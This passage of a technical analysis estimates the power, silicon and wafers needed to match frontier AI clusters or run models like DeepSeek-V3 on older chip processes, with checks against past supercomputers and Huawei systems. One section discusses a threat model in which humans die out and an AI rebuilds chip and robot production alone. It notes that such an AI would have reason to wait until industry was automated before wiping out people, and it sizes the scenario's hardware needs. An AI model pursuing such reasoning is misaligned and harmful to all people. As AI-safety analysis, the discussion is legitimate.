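| 40nm | 6–10 | 1.0–1.7 | 1.5–2.4 | 52,000–87,000 | 15–24 |
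| 65nm | 12–20 | 2.1–3.5 | 2.9–4.9 | 105,000–174,000 | 29–49 |

Going from 28nm to 40nm would increase the estimate by less than the uncertainty about utilisation. At 65nm, the Cluster A site would draw about as much power as three to five large nuclear reactors produce.

### How large is that?

Epoch AI gives the peak demand of several places, which puts the estimates in proportion.

| | Gigawatts |
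|---|---|
| Port version of Cluster A | 1.0–1.7 |
| New Zealand, peak demand | 7 |
| M40 version of Cluster A | 8.9 |
| Port version of Cluster B | 10–17 |
| New York City, peak demand | 11 |
| Netherlands, peak demand | 19 |
| The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, combined | 20.4 |
| New York State, peak demand | 31 |
| M40 version of Cluster B | 89 |

The port version of Cluster A is no larger than what companies already build. It would use about as much power as 1.0 to 1.7 million American homes, based on Epoch AI's figure of a million homes per gigawatt. Colossus 2 has enough IT power to run it, but modern chips do almost 15 times as much computing with the same power.

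The M40 version is already outside that range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading AI machine of June 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. That machine would do 200 times as many operations per second as Cluster A.

Cluster B would be a national project even with the port. It would need 10 to 17 GW, which is at least half the combined power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and a third to a little over half of the 30 GW needed to run every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. The United States added 41 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to figures cited by Ardestani and colleagues, so the ported cluster would take a quarter to two-fifths of a year's additions, which is hard but conceivable for a large country.

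The M40 version of Cluster B would need 89 GW, which is more than two years of additions to American generating capacity at the 2024 rate. Epoch AI (2025) puts 30 GW at about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 90% of the average load on the British grid, so 89 GW would be about 15% of the American load, or 2.7 times the British load.

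## Do machines already built on older processes bear the estimates out?

Existing machines broadly support the estimates. Two of the fastest supercomputers of the 2010s ran on 28nm-era processors, and enough copies of them to match Cluster A would draw 6 to 12 GW, in line with the 6.3 GW of IT power estimated for M40s. Nobody has built anything like the 28nm port, so its estimate of 0.7 to 1.2 GW has only indirect support. Some of that support comes from Huawei's AI systems, which use a 7nm-class process and need 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Nvidia's recent hardware.

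### Titan and Sunway TaihuLight

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee brought Titan into service in 2012. It had 18,688 nodes, each with a 28nm Nvidia K20X GPU and a 16-core AMD processor. China's supercomputing centre in Wuxi followed in 2016 with Sunway TaihuLight, which has 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and no GPUs. The TaihuLight figures below come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), which compares TaihuLight with newer machines.

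| | Titan | Sunway TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 18,688 | 40,960 |
| Peak, 64-bit (petaFLOPS) | 27.1 | 125.4 |
| Measured on Linpack (petaFLOPS) | 17.6 | 93 |
| Share of peak | 65% | 74% |
| Power (MW) | 8.2 | 15.3 |

A petaFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS. Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The power figures exclude cooling for the building.

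Dongarra lists no process node for TaihuLight. Most accounts describe its processor as a 28nm chip, which is likely but unconfirmed. At peak, the whole machine does 8.2 billion 64-bit operations a second per watt. The 28nm K20X GPU on its own does 5.6 billion, and Nvidia's first 16nm data-centre GPU, also from 2016, does about 18 billion. A custom 28nm chip could plausibly fall between them.

Titan is a useful check on the overheads used to convert chip power to IT power. Its GPUs are rated at 235 W each, or 4.4 MW in total, and the whole machine drew 1.87 times that. The estimates for old chips use a combined overhead of 1.74. Titan's ratio is 7% higher, a small difference given that it had one CPU for every GPU and the estimates assume one for every four.

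The number of copies needed to match Cluster A depends on the numerical precision used for the comparison. Nvidia rates the H100 at 34 TFLOPS in FP64, so 100,000 of them reach 3,400 petaFLOPS. In FP16 they reach 98,900. The K20X has no FP16 units and would have to do that work in FP32, where it peaks at 3.95 TFLOPS. The FP32 speed of TaihuLight's processor is less clear. Researchers who moved neural-network software to it reported the same peak speed in FP32 as in FP64, but the table also covers the case where FP32 is twice as fast.

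| To match Cluster A | Copies | Processors (millions) | IT power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, by 64-bit peak | 125 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Titan, by FP16 | 1,340 | 25 | 11 |
| TaihuLight, by 64-bit peak | 27 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| TaihuLight, by FP16 | 390–790 | 16–32 | 6–12 |

For Titan the two answers differ by a factor of 11. An H100 is 29 times as fast in FP16 as in 64-bit, because of its tensor cores. A K20X is three times as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit, and gets no faster at lower precision. Dividing 29 by three gives almost 10, which accounts for most of the gap. The rest comes from Titan's CPUs, which count towards its 64-bit peak but not towards the FP16 sum.

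The FP16 rows, which are the relevant ones for AI, support the M40 estimate. Titan works out at 110 kW of IT power per H100e, compared with 63 kW for M40s. The M40 does 1.6 times as much FP32 work per watt as Titan's K20X, which explains nearly all of the difference.

The 64-bit rows provide a limited check on the port. An H100 does 8.7 times as much 64-bit work per watt as a K20X, which is within the port's estimated range of six to ten times an H100's power. The agreement is partly luck, because Nvidia gave 64-bit units a smaller share of the H100's silicon than of the K20X's, which makes the old chip look better than it would in a comparison of processes alone.

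Both machines have far fewer chips than the estimates call for. The port version of Cluster A has about 41 times as many processors as TaihuLight, and the M40 version has nearly 800 times as many GPUs as Titan. The simulation of 16 million GTX 580s is the only evidence at that scale. Titan and TaihuLight show that tens of thousands of chips can work on one problem at two-thirds to three-quarters of their peak if the problem is mostly matrix arithmetic, as Linpack is. On HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory and communication, TaihuLight reaches only 0.3% of its peak, according to Dongarra, and the much newer El Capitan reaches 0.6%. Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, so its efficiency should be closer to Linpack's, but a badly balanced port could fall some way towards the HPCG figure.

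TaihuLight also suggests that the floor-space estimate for the port is high. Its 40 cabinets occupy 605 m² and draw 25 kW per square metre, while ordinary 20 kW racks with their aisles draw about 8 kW per square metre. At TaihuLight's density, the port version of Cluster A would need 28,000 to 48,000 m² of computer rooms rather than 90,000 to 150,000, but the builder would have to design special water-cooled cabinets.

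The gap between 64-bit and FP16 performance also affects new machines. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with no GPUs, took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in the next edition (TOP500, 2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives it a Linpack result of 2,198 petaFLOPS on 42.2 MW. In peak 64-bit arithmetic, it equals about 80,000 H100s. Its FP16 peak is only four times its 64-bit peak, so in FP16 it equals about 11,000 H100s and needs 3.8 kW per H100e. Its makers have not disclosed the manufacturing process, but Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* suggests SMIC's 7nm-class line as the obvious candidate. LineShine came fourth on a mixed-precision version of Linpack, which is closer to AI training.

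A country's place in the supercomputer rankings is therefore a poor guide to its AI capacity.

### Huawei's 7nm-class systems

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces SemiAnalysis's comparison of the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The last two rows are calculated by division, counting one H100e as 989 TFLOPS.

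| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak 16-bit throughput (petaFLOPS) | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power, with networking (kW) | 559 | 145 |
| H100e | 303 | 182 |
| kW per H100e | 1.84 | 0.80 |

CloudMatrix is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack but draws 3.9 times the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of compute. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips with more networking and memory. The system has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for each accelerator, and 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's. It also takes up much more space, averaging 19 H100e per rack against Nvidia's 182.

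The manufacturing process probably accounts for the smaller part of that 2.3. Each 910C, with its share of the system, draws about 1.46 kW and does 79% of an H100's 16-bit work. An H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1.45 kW. The 7nm-class system therefore uses 1.27 times as much power per operation as an H100 cluster, a little less than the factor of 1.42 between 7nm and 5nm in *Defying Moore*. The remaining factor of 1.8 is the improvement from the H100 to the GB200, both of which use TSMC 5nm-class processes.

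These comparisons all use theoretical peak speeds. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their peak in use than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

Huawei's Horinger site uses the same hardware at the scale of a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the site's first working building to June 2025, with 19,000 H100e on 42 MW. Two more buildings had brought it to its present size by August 2026. The next table compares it with other sites that Epoch AI tracks. The Ulanqab and Colossus 1 figures come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Colossus 1* (2026).

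| Site | Chips | Thousand H100e | IT power (MW) | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,475 | 1,246 | 0.84 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276 | 340 | 1.23 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123 | 221 | 1.80 |
| Horinger | Ascend 910C, 910B | 81 | 170 | 2.10 |

Horinger needs 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. A November 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. That share is consistent with the August figure of 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). With the newer count of 1.475 million, the share is 5.5%.

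Nobody outside Huawei has metered the site. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated the site's power by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips, about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators are consistent with the result. But the ratio of power to computing stays between 2.1 and 2.2 kW at every stage of the site's growth, which suggests that Epoch AI assumed a chip efficiency in its calculation. The 2.1 kW figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although it agrees fairly well with the CloudMatrix specifications.

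These systems also depend on parts that a country limited to its own factories would lack. TSMC made most of the 910C's dies, which reached Huawei through intermediaries despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts TSMC's total supply for Ascend chips at 2.9 million dies. Samsung made most of the high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 relies more on Chinese factories. Epoch AI reports that it has two logic dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of about 665 mm². The dies were probably made smaller to raise the yield. At 0.5 defects per cm², Murphy's formula gives a yield of 8% for the larger die and 19% for the smaller. One version of the 950 also seems to use slower, more ordinary memory, because Chinese high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The port's designers would face the same choices about die size and memory.

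The 950 reaches only about half an H100's 8-bit throughput. Epoch AI expects Horinger to add a building filled with 950s by early 2028. Its projections imply that the building will provide 37,000 H100e on 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100e. Some of that power may be spare capacity. If not, Huawei's efficiency will get worse as it moves away from TSMC's dies.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, which is less than Cluster B and under 4% of what Nvidia will ship.

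### Wei Shaojun's 14nm chip

Some engineers think better design could nearly close the gap. In a November 2025 speech, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, proposed bonding 14nm logic directly to 18nm memory. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he said the design would offer performance "comparable to NVIDIA's 4 nm GPUs" with 85% less energy than traditional architectures and at 57% of the cost.

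The reasoning behind the idea is sound, because it would reduce the energy of moving data, which newer processes have cut only slowly. Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon face to face through copper contacts less than 10 micrometres apart, so data travels a very short distance. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives the example of AMD's bonded cache memory, which moves 2.5 TB/s at 0.05 pJ per bit, against 1 to 10 pJ for an ordinary link between chips. At the H100's memory speed, the bonded link would use about 1 W and the ordinary link 27 to 270 W. Bonding wouldn't change the energy the memory uses to read its own cells.

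Wei described a chip with 120 TFLOPS at 60 W, or 2 TFLOPS per watt. His comparison with Nvidia depends entirely on the number format, which he did not give.

| If Wei's 120 TFLOPS are | Wei's chip (TFLOPS per watt) | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 4-bit | 2.0 | not supported | 8.3 |

If he meant 16-bit, his chip would match Nvidia's B200 and his claim would be true as stated. If he meant 4-bit, the chip would be about four times worse than a B200 and five times worse than the newer B300, the comparison Tom's Hardware makes.

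The energy saving is hard to reconcile with any recent Nvidia chip. Wei applied it to a centre performing 10²¹ operations a second, which is the size of Cluster B if the operations are 16-bit. At 2 TFLOPS per watt, its chips would draw 500 MW. If that is an 85% saving, the alternative would draw 3.3 GW and do 0.3 TFLOPS per watt. An H100 does more than four times as much per watt in 16-bit arithmetic, so the baseline must be much less efficient. According to Tom's Hardware, Wei compared the chip's efficiency with Intel's Xeon processors, which may explain the low baseline.

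Tom's Hardware calls the proposal "strictly hypothetical" and says there is no evidence that such a chip exists or that China could make it. Without a chip, the estimates can't be checked against measurements.

It would also be little help to someone confined to 28nm. Between 28nm and 16nm, chipmakers changed from flat transistors to ones with upright fins, which leak less and switch at a lower voltage. If the logic accounts for nearly all of Wei's 60 W, the same chip at 28nm would draw about 200 W, based on TSMC's figures. Eight of them would match an H100 in FP16 and draw about 1.6 kW, much less than the port's 4 to 7 kW. But that result depends on the most favourable number format, 18nm memory and a bonding process that a 28nm factory would not have.

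### A simulated 12nm chip

The best-documented claim comes from *Defying Moore*, which is also the source of the scaling table and speed-up formula used in the estimates. It describes a 12nm accelerator called Galileo. Like a GPU, Galileo has many small tiles that compute in parallel, but it drops the GPU's large register files and 64-bit hardware. Small helper cores send data to the tiles in advance, so the multipliers wait less. The design exists only in a computer model, which replays the sequence of operations from real neural networks and estimates the time, area and energy of each.

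The comparison uses Nvidia's published results on MLPerf, a standard set of AI workloads.

| | Galileo, small | Nvidia A100 | Galileo, large | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit TFLOPS | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Speed in training, relative to the Nvidia chip | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

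The H100 here is a slower 350 W version of the one that defines an H100e. The large Galileo has a 22% lower peak than this H100 but slightly outperforms it on average, because Galileo's multipliers are idle less often. Galileo is slower on BERT training, the test closest to training a large language model. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit floating point, which a 12nm chip could also support.

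The speed claim is plausible, but the power claim needs more caution. In training, the large Galileo is supposed to be three times as power-efficient as the H100 while running only 1.1 times as fast. It would therefore draw a little over a third of the H100's power, even though both chips are rated at 350 W. The power claim depends on the simulated energy per operation, which only a finished chip can confirm.

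The article's limit of 2.9 on the speed-up from 12nm to 3nm also has a problem. The 64% share of time for arithmetic in that sum belongs to a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as an H100. The formula needs the split on the old chip, where arithmetic is 14.5 times slower and takes up far more of the time. Starting from the 3nm chip's split, the old chip takes

0.64 × 14.5 + 0.26 × 1 + 0.10 × 2.6 ≈ 9.8

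times as long. If this reading is right, the gap between 12nm and 3nm is closer to ten than to three for arithmetic-heavy work. The same correction explains why the result can't be carried back to 28nm. A 28nm die needs about 16.5 times as long for the arithmetic of an H100, and on that split it would take about 11 times as long overall, even with an H100's memory beside it.

An older process does not rule out fast memory. AMD sold a 28nm graphics card with high-bandwidth memory, the Radeon R9 Fury X, in 2015, though it had only 4 GB at 512 GB/s.

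Galileo can still give a rough idea of how much a specialised design might improve on the port. Moving the large version from 12nm to 16nm multiplies its power by 1.29, and moving it from 16nm to 28nm multiplies it by a further 3.3 on TSMC's figures. Scaling up to the full H100's throughput gives:

- power: 350 W × 1.29 × 3.3 × (989 ÷ 590) ≈ 2.5 kW per H100e
- silicon at Galileo's 2.4 GHz: 830 mm² × 1.16 × 2 × (989 ÷ 590) ≈ 3,200 mm²
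- silicon at the M40's 1.11 GHz: 3,200 mm² × (2.4 ÷ 1.11) ≈ 7,000 mm²

The port needs 4 to 7 kW and 9,900 mm². With the same overheads, a Cluster A site of 28nm Galileos would draw about 0.6 GW, roughly half as much as the port and three times as much as an H100 site. The real figure would probably be higher, because *Defying Moore* models one chip at a time and leaves out the network, and at 28nm a dozen large dies would have to share the work of each H100.

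## How much smaller is the task of running a model than of training one?

Someone with a 28nm factory may not need to match a frontier cluster. Companies build clusters that large to train new models and serve millions of customers, and running a model that someone else has already trained and published takes far less hardware. At the serving efficiency that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own model in 2025, 100,000 copies writing at once would need about 32,000 dies of the 28nm port, or 630 logic wafers. The site would draw 19 to 34 MW, about 2% of what the port version of Cluster A needs.

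It is much less clear whether 100,000 copies of such a model would be enough. Published estimates of the compute a human-level AI needs differ by a factor of a billion or more.

### Why running a model takes less

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model whose weights form many separate blocks, with each token passing through only a few of them. Each token uses about 37 billion weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training at about 250 billion operations per token. DeepSeek trained the model on roughly 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That took about two months on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links.

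Running a trained model (inference) needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the work of a training step, or roughly 83 billion operations per token. Generating 20 tokens a second takes 1.7 TFLOPS, a quarter of what one M40 can do.

Memory is the harder part. In training, big matrix multiplications let a chip use each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. A model that is writing has to finish one token before it can start the next. The chip then multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers and uses each weight once. With 8-bit weights, DeepSeek-V3 needs 37 GB of reading per token:

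- H100 memory speed: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 37 GB ≈ 90 tokens a second
- arithmetic at that rate: 90 × 83 billion ≈ 7.5 TFLOPS, under 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak

Operators get around this by generating text for many users at once, so that each weight they fetch serves all of them. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far and saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 KB of cache per token of text, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

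### One copy, a thousand and a hundred thousand

DeepSeek's figures cover 24 hours of real traffic. The model took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, and its average output speed was 20–22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the throughput of a server with eight H800s as 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second. Together these give the size of the fleet:

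- writing: 168 billion ÷ 86,400 s ÷ 14,800 ≈ 131 servers
- reading: 608 billion ÷ 86,400 s ÷ 73,700 ≈ 95 servers
- total: about 227 servers, or 1,815 H800s
- texts in progress at any moment: 1.94 million tokens a second ÷ 21 ≈ 93,000

So one H800 supports about 51 copies, if a copy means one stream of text at 21 tokens a second. The port needs 16.5 dies to do the same work, and their GDDR5 has enough capacity and bandwidth for it.

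A single copy running alone still needs all 671 GB of weights in memory, even though no other copies share them. At 12 GB per die, as on the M40, the weights take 56 dies and the KV cache takes one more.

| Copies | H800s | Port dies | Logic wafers | Memory wafers | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, alone | 9 | 57 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 35–60 kW |
| 1,000 | 20–40 | 320–650 | 6–13 | 8–16 | 0.2–0.7 MW |
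| 100,000 | 1,960 | 32,000 | 630 | 780 | 19–34 MW |

The row for 1,000 copies has a wider range because DeepSeek's efficiency depends on scale. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many servers so that each expert handles a steady stream of tokens, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) shows that output per server rises with the number of servers working together. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives some idea of the penalty for running at a smaller scale. It reports a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per GPU for a model of the same design, while DeepSeek's own fleet handled about 2,770, counting output and only the input it had to process. The two figures come from different mixes of input and output, so a factor of two is only a rough allowance.

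A single copy of the model would use only two or three of the 3,400 TFLOPS its 57 dies could provide, so the chips would mostly idle and the real power draw might be a quarter of the rated figure. A builder who wanted only one copy could do better by attaching much more memory to fewer dies. Reading 37 GB twenty-one times a second takes about 780 GB/s, which three dies could manage with GDDR5, but they would need some 1,340 memory chips in total and a memory controller that no GPU of 2015 had. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar approach with modern parts, in which software runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics card.

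Old GPUs also do relatively better here than in the comparison with Cluster A. DeepSeek's H800s averaged only about 23% of their 16-bit peak, or 4.5 TFLOPS per copy. If M40s could run at their full peak, 66,000 of them would support 100,000 copies. If they reached only the same share of peak as the H800s, it would take 284,000. The site would therefore draw 40 to 170 MW, and the actual figure is probably somewhere in the middle, because M40s have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed.

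Even training a model of this class is a much smaller job than matching Cluster A. The port version of DeepSeek's 2,048 training GPUs would need about 34,000 dies, nearly the same number as running 100,000 copies. At 40% utilisation, the 57 dies that can hold one copy would take more than 80 years to train the model.

Running a model takes far fewer wafers than training one, so smaller factories could make the logic for it. A pilot line making 30 wafers a month would need about 93 years for the port version of Cluster A, but 21 months for the logic in 100,000 copies. A line making 1,000 wafers a month would need 19 days for that logic. Memory would still have to come from a second line or from stock.

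### Long documents and fast answers

DeepSeek's users in early 2025 mostly had short conversations. AI agents that write software or run long projects keep much more text in context. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a new benchmark, built from real coding sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. At 70 KB per token, the KV cache for one such session takes 9.8 GB. 100,000 copies would need 980 TB, but the 32,000 port dies have only 390 TB.

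Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier text, normally reads that whole cache for each new token. At 21 tokens a second, this takes about 206 GB/s per copy, or 70% of an M40's memory speed. Long sessions would therefore raise the requirement to roughly 82,000 dies, two and a half times the figure in the table. Newer models use sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache, but the cache still has to be stored.

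Twenty-one tokens a second is about 950 English words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Running continuously, one copy would write 1.8 million tokens a day. This is ample for research, programming, correspondence or planning, although models that reason at length before answering use many of their tokens on reasoning. A 2,000-token chain of reasoning takes a minute and a half, which would be too slow for steering a robot's hand, so a smaller, faster controller would have to handle the movements and query the large model occasionally.

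Generating tokens faster for each user greatly reduces total throughput. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut total output per GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Memory speed is often not the limit. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 TB/s, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026 with 744 billion weights, has to read 42 GB per token in 8-bit form, so one user should be able to get about 1,500 tokens a second. Ordinary software reached at most 136, and a specialised program called TileRT reached 494. Most of the time went on starting and synchronising thousands of small tasks.

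The same calculation gives the single copy on 57 port dies a ceiling of about 440 tokens a second. If it fell short of that ceiling by the same proportion, it would run at 40 to 140 tokens a second.

The network also limits speed, because tokens must cross it twice in every layer, to reach the chips that hold their experts and to return. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 400-gigabit link caps an H800 system at 67 tokens a second per user when each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Seventeen port dies with the links suggested earlier, at 48 gigabits a second each way, would together have about twice the capacity of that 400-gigabit link. Splitting each expert further would use some of that capacity, but 21 tokens a second still looks safely achievable.

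### How much compute is enough?

DeepSeek-V3 has known limits, and much better models have appeared since. But the argument about old chips is often about a hypothetical AI as able as a skilled person. Nobody knows how much computing power that would take, so people have used the human brain for comparison.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI-safety work, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Carlsmith saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed, according to *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. His method counts the signals passing between neurons and assigns each a number of operations. He compared this to studying an existing bridge to estimate how many bricks are enough to build one,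 though a better design might need fewer.

A rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second happens to equal exactly one H100e. Matching it at 28nm takes 17 port dies, or a third of a wafer, and 10 to 17 kW for the site. Matching it with M40s takes 145 cards and 89 kW, compared with about 20 W for a human brain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks Carlsmith's number is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he starts from 10¹⁴ synapses that each carry 0.1 to 1 signals a second and allows one operation per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. He argues that even this is too high because it estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons. Multiplying two numbers on a laptop takes a few clock cycles, while simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor to get the same answer takes vastly more. Byrnes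 would reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100 for this reason, though he says he has no justification for that particular figure. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

| Source | Operations a second | Port dies | Logic wafers | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, conservative upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 2 | 0.03 | 1–1.7 kW |
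| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 17 | 0.3 | 10–17 kW |
| Metaculus forecasters, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 | 100 | 3–5 MW |
| AI Impacts, median of published estimates | 10¹⁸ | 17,000 | 330 | 10–17 MW |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 17 million | 330,000 | 10–17 GW |

The last row is Cluster B, for a single brain. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* found published estimates of the brain's computing power from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so the table leaves out the top of the range. The six- to tenfold increase in power from using 28nm chips is small compared with that uncertainty. The port version of Cluster A could run 100,000 human-level minds at Carlsmith's central figure and 100 at the AI Impacts median.

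These numbers also hold only if the work suits the chip. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that signals between neurons are "highly sparse ops". A GPU gets near its peak speed only on dense matrices, which keep all its multipliers in use. On sparse work it spends much of its time fetching scattered numbers, so 10¹⁴ useful operations might take a far larger chip than the rating implies.

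Memory may matter more than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of useful information, then raised this to 100 GB in 2024 after a reader pointed to people who have memorised thousands of books. One port die could hold 10 GB, and nine could hold 100 GB. Byrnes says he could be badly wrong, and that the right count could be one number per synapse. That would take 10 to 100 TB, or 830 to 8,300 dies, regardless of how much arithmetic the system needs. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, argued that because of this memory requirement, training such a system would take around a thousand GPUs.

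The weakest part of Byrnes's case is that it depends on an algorithm nobody has found. He expects language models to need important new ideas before they can do everything a person can. If his estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers missed a principle of intelligence and made up for it with brute force. His probabilities are also for a point about three years after people learn how to build such an AI. DeepSeek's 4.5 TFLOPS per copy supports his case to some extent, since the model has broad knowledge and writes faster than any person on a twentieth of the computing power he estimates. But it doesn't do everything a person can, and his estimate is for an AI that does.

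### Would a simpler chip industry do?

Byrnes cares about these numbers partly because of Cotra's question of whether AI systems could keep going without people. In a 2025 online exchange, he imagined everyone dying at once and leaving one capable AI with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which scavenge more chips and panels and build more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last 30 years and GPUs can last decades with care, so the AI would have plenty of time to work out how to make new ones.

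He also argued that a minimal chip industry would be far simpler than today's, which companies have optimised for cost. His example was electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. The machines are much easier to build than extreme-ultraviolet ones and have finer resolution. They are so slow that no business would fill square kilometres with them, though an AI with no competitors might.

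How slow depends on the charge the beam has to deliver. Assume it must expose half of a 300mm wafer at a typical 30 microcoulombs per cm², with a beam current of 100 nanoamps:

707 cm² × 0.5 × 30 µC/cm² ÷ 100 nA ≈ 106,000 seconds ≈ 29 hours

That is for one layer, and with 40 layers a machine would finish about seven and a half wafers a year. Making the 630 logic wafers for 100,000 copies of DeepSeek's model would take 84 machines working for a year, while the port version of Cluster A would take 4,400. The smaller target makes his idea look much less extravagant. But the calculation covers only lithography, and leaves out the etching, deposition and pure chemicals that every layer also needs.

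The main reply came from a commenter who thought that chips and robots depend on ordinary industry far more than Byrnes allowed. The commenter expected power grids to fail within days and generators to break within weeks or months, and argued that none of the rebuilding could start without electricity. With trade and supply chains gone, AI systems would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, by the commenter's estimate, partly because they would have so little compute.

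Byrnes answered that he had specified a solar panel to leave out the grid. The commenter, who had missed this, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. They still disagreed about speed, which matters for strategy because if wiping out people also wrecked the industry an AI needs, the AI would have a strong reason to wait until it had automated that industry.

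Byrnes wrote that his scenario "basically falls apart" if running each robot takes 10,000 high-end GPUs. A model like DeepSeek's needs far fewer, with nine H800s enough for a copy that runs alone. At 28nm, a lone copy would still need 35 to 60 kW at full rating, or roughly 175 to 300 kW of solar panels to cover nights and clouds, plus batteries. Further copies would add almost nothing to these requirements until the 57 dies are busy, so the scenario looks much more workable once the AI has a few dozen robots to direct from the same machine.

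### Better algorithms shrink both sides

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI estimated from language models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to train to a given level halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months per halving. OpenAI had earlier found much slower progress in image recognition, a 44-fold reduction over seven years.

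The port's whole site needs five to eight times as much electricity as an H100 site. At Epoch AI's rate, a year and a half to two years of progress would make up for that difference, and about two and a half years would make up for the extra wafers. A builder with a port of Cluster A could then train roughly what an H100 cluster using a fifth or less of the power could have trained two years earlier.

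More recent evidence comes from individual models and is harder to turn into a rate. Zhao and colleagues say their mixture-of-experts design matches or beats ordinary models with a tenth of the compute. It uses 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. This is their company's own claim, and the gap is much smaller against Alibaba's 72-billion-weight model, which needs 394 billion. The design also needs more memory than Llama, since it has 671 billion weights to Llama's 405 billion. On old chips with plenty of cheap memory, the saving in compute is worth the extra memory.

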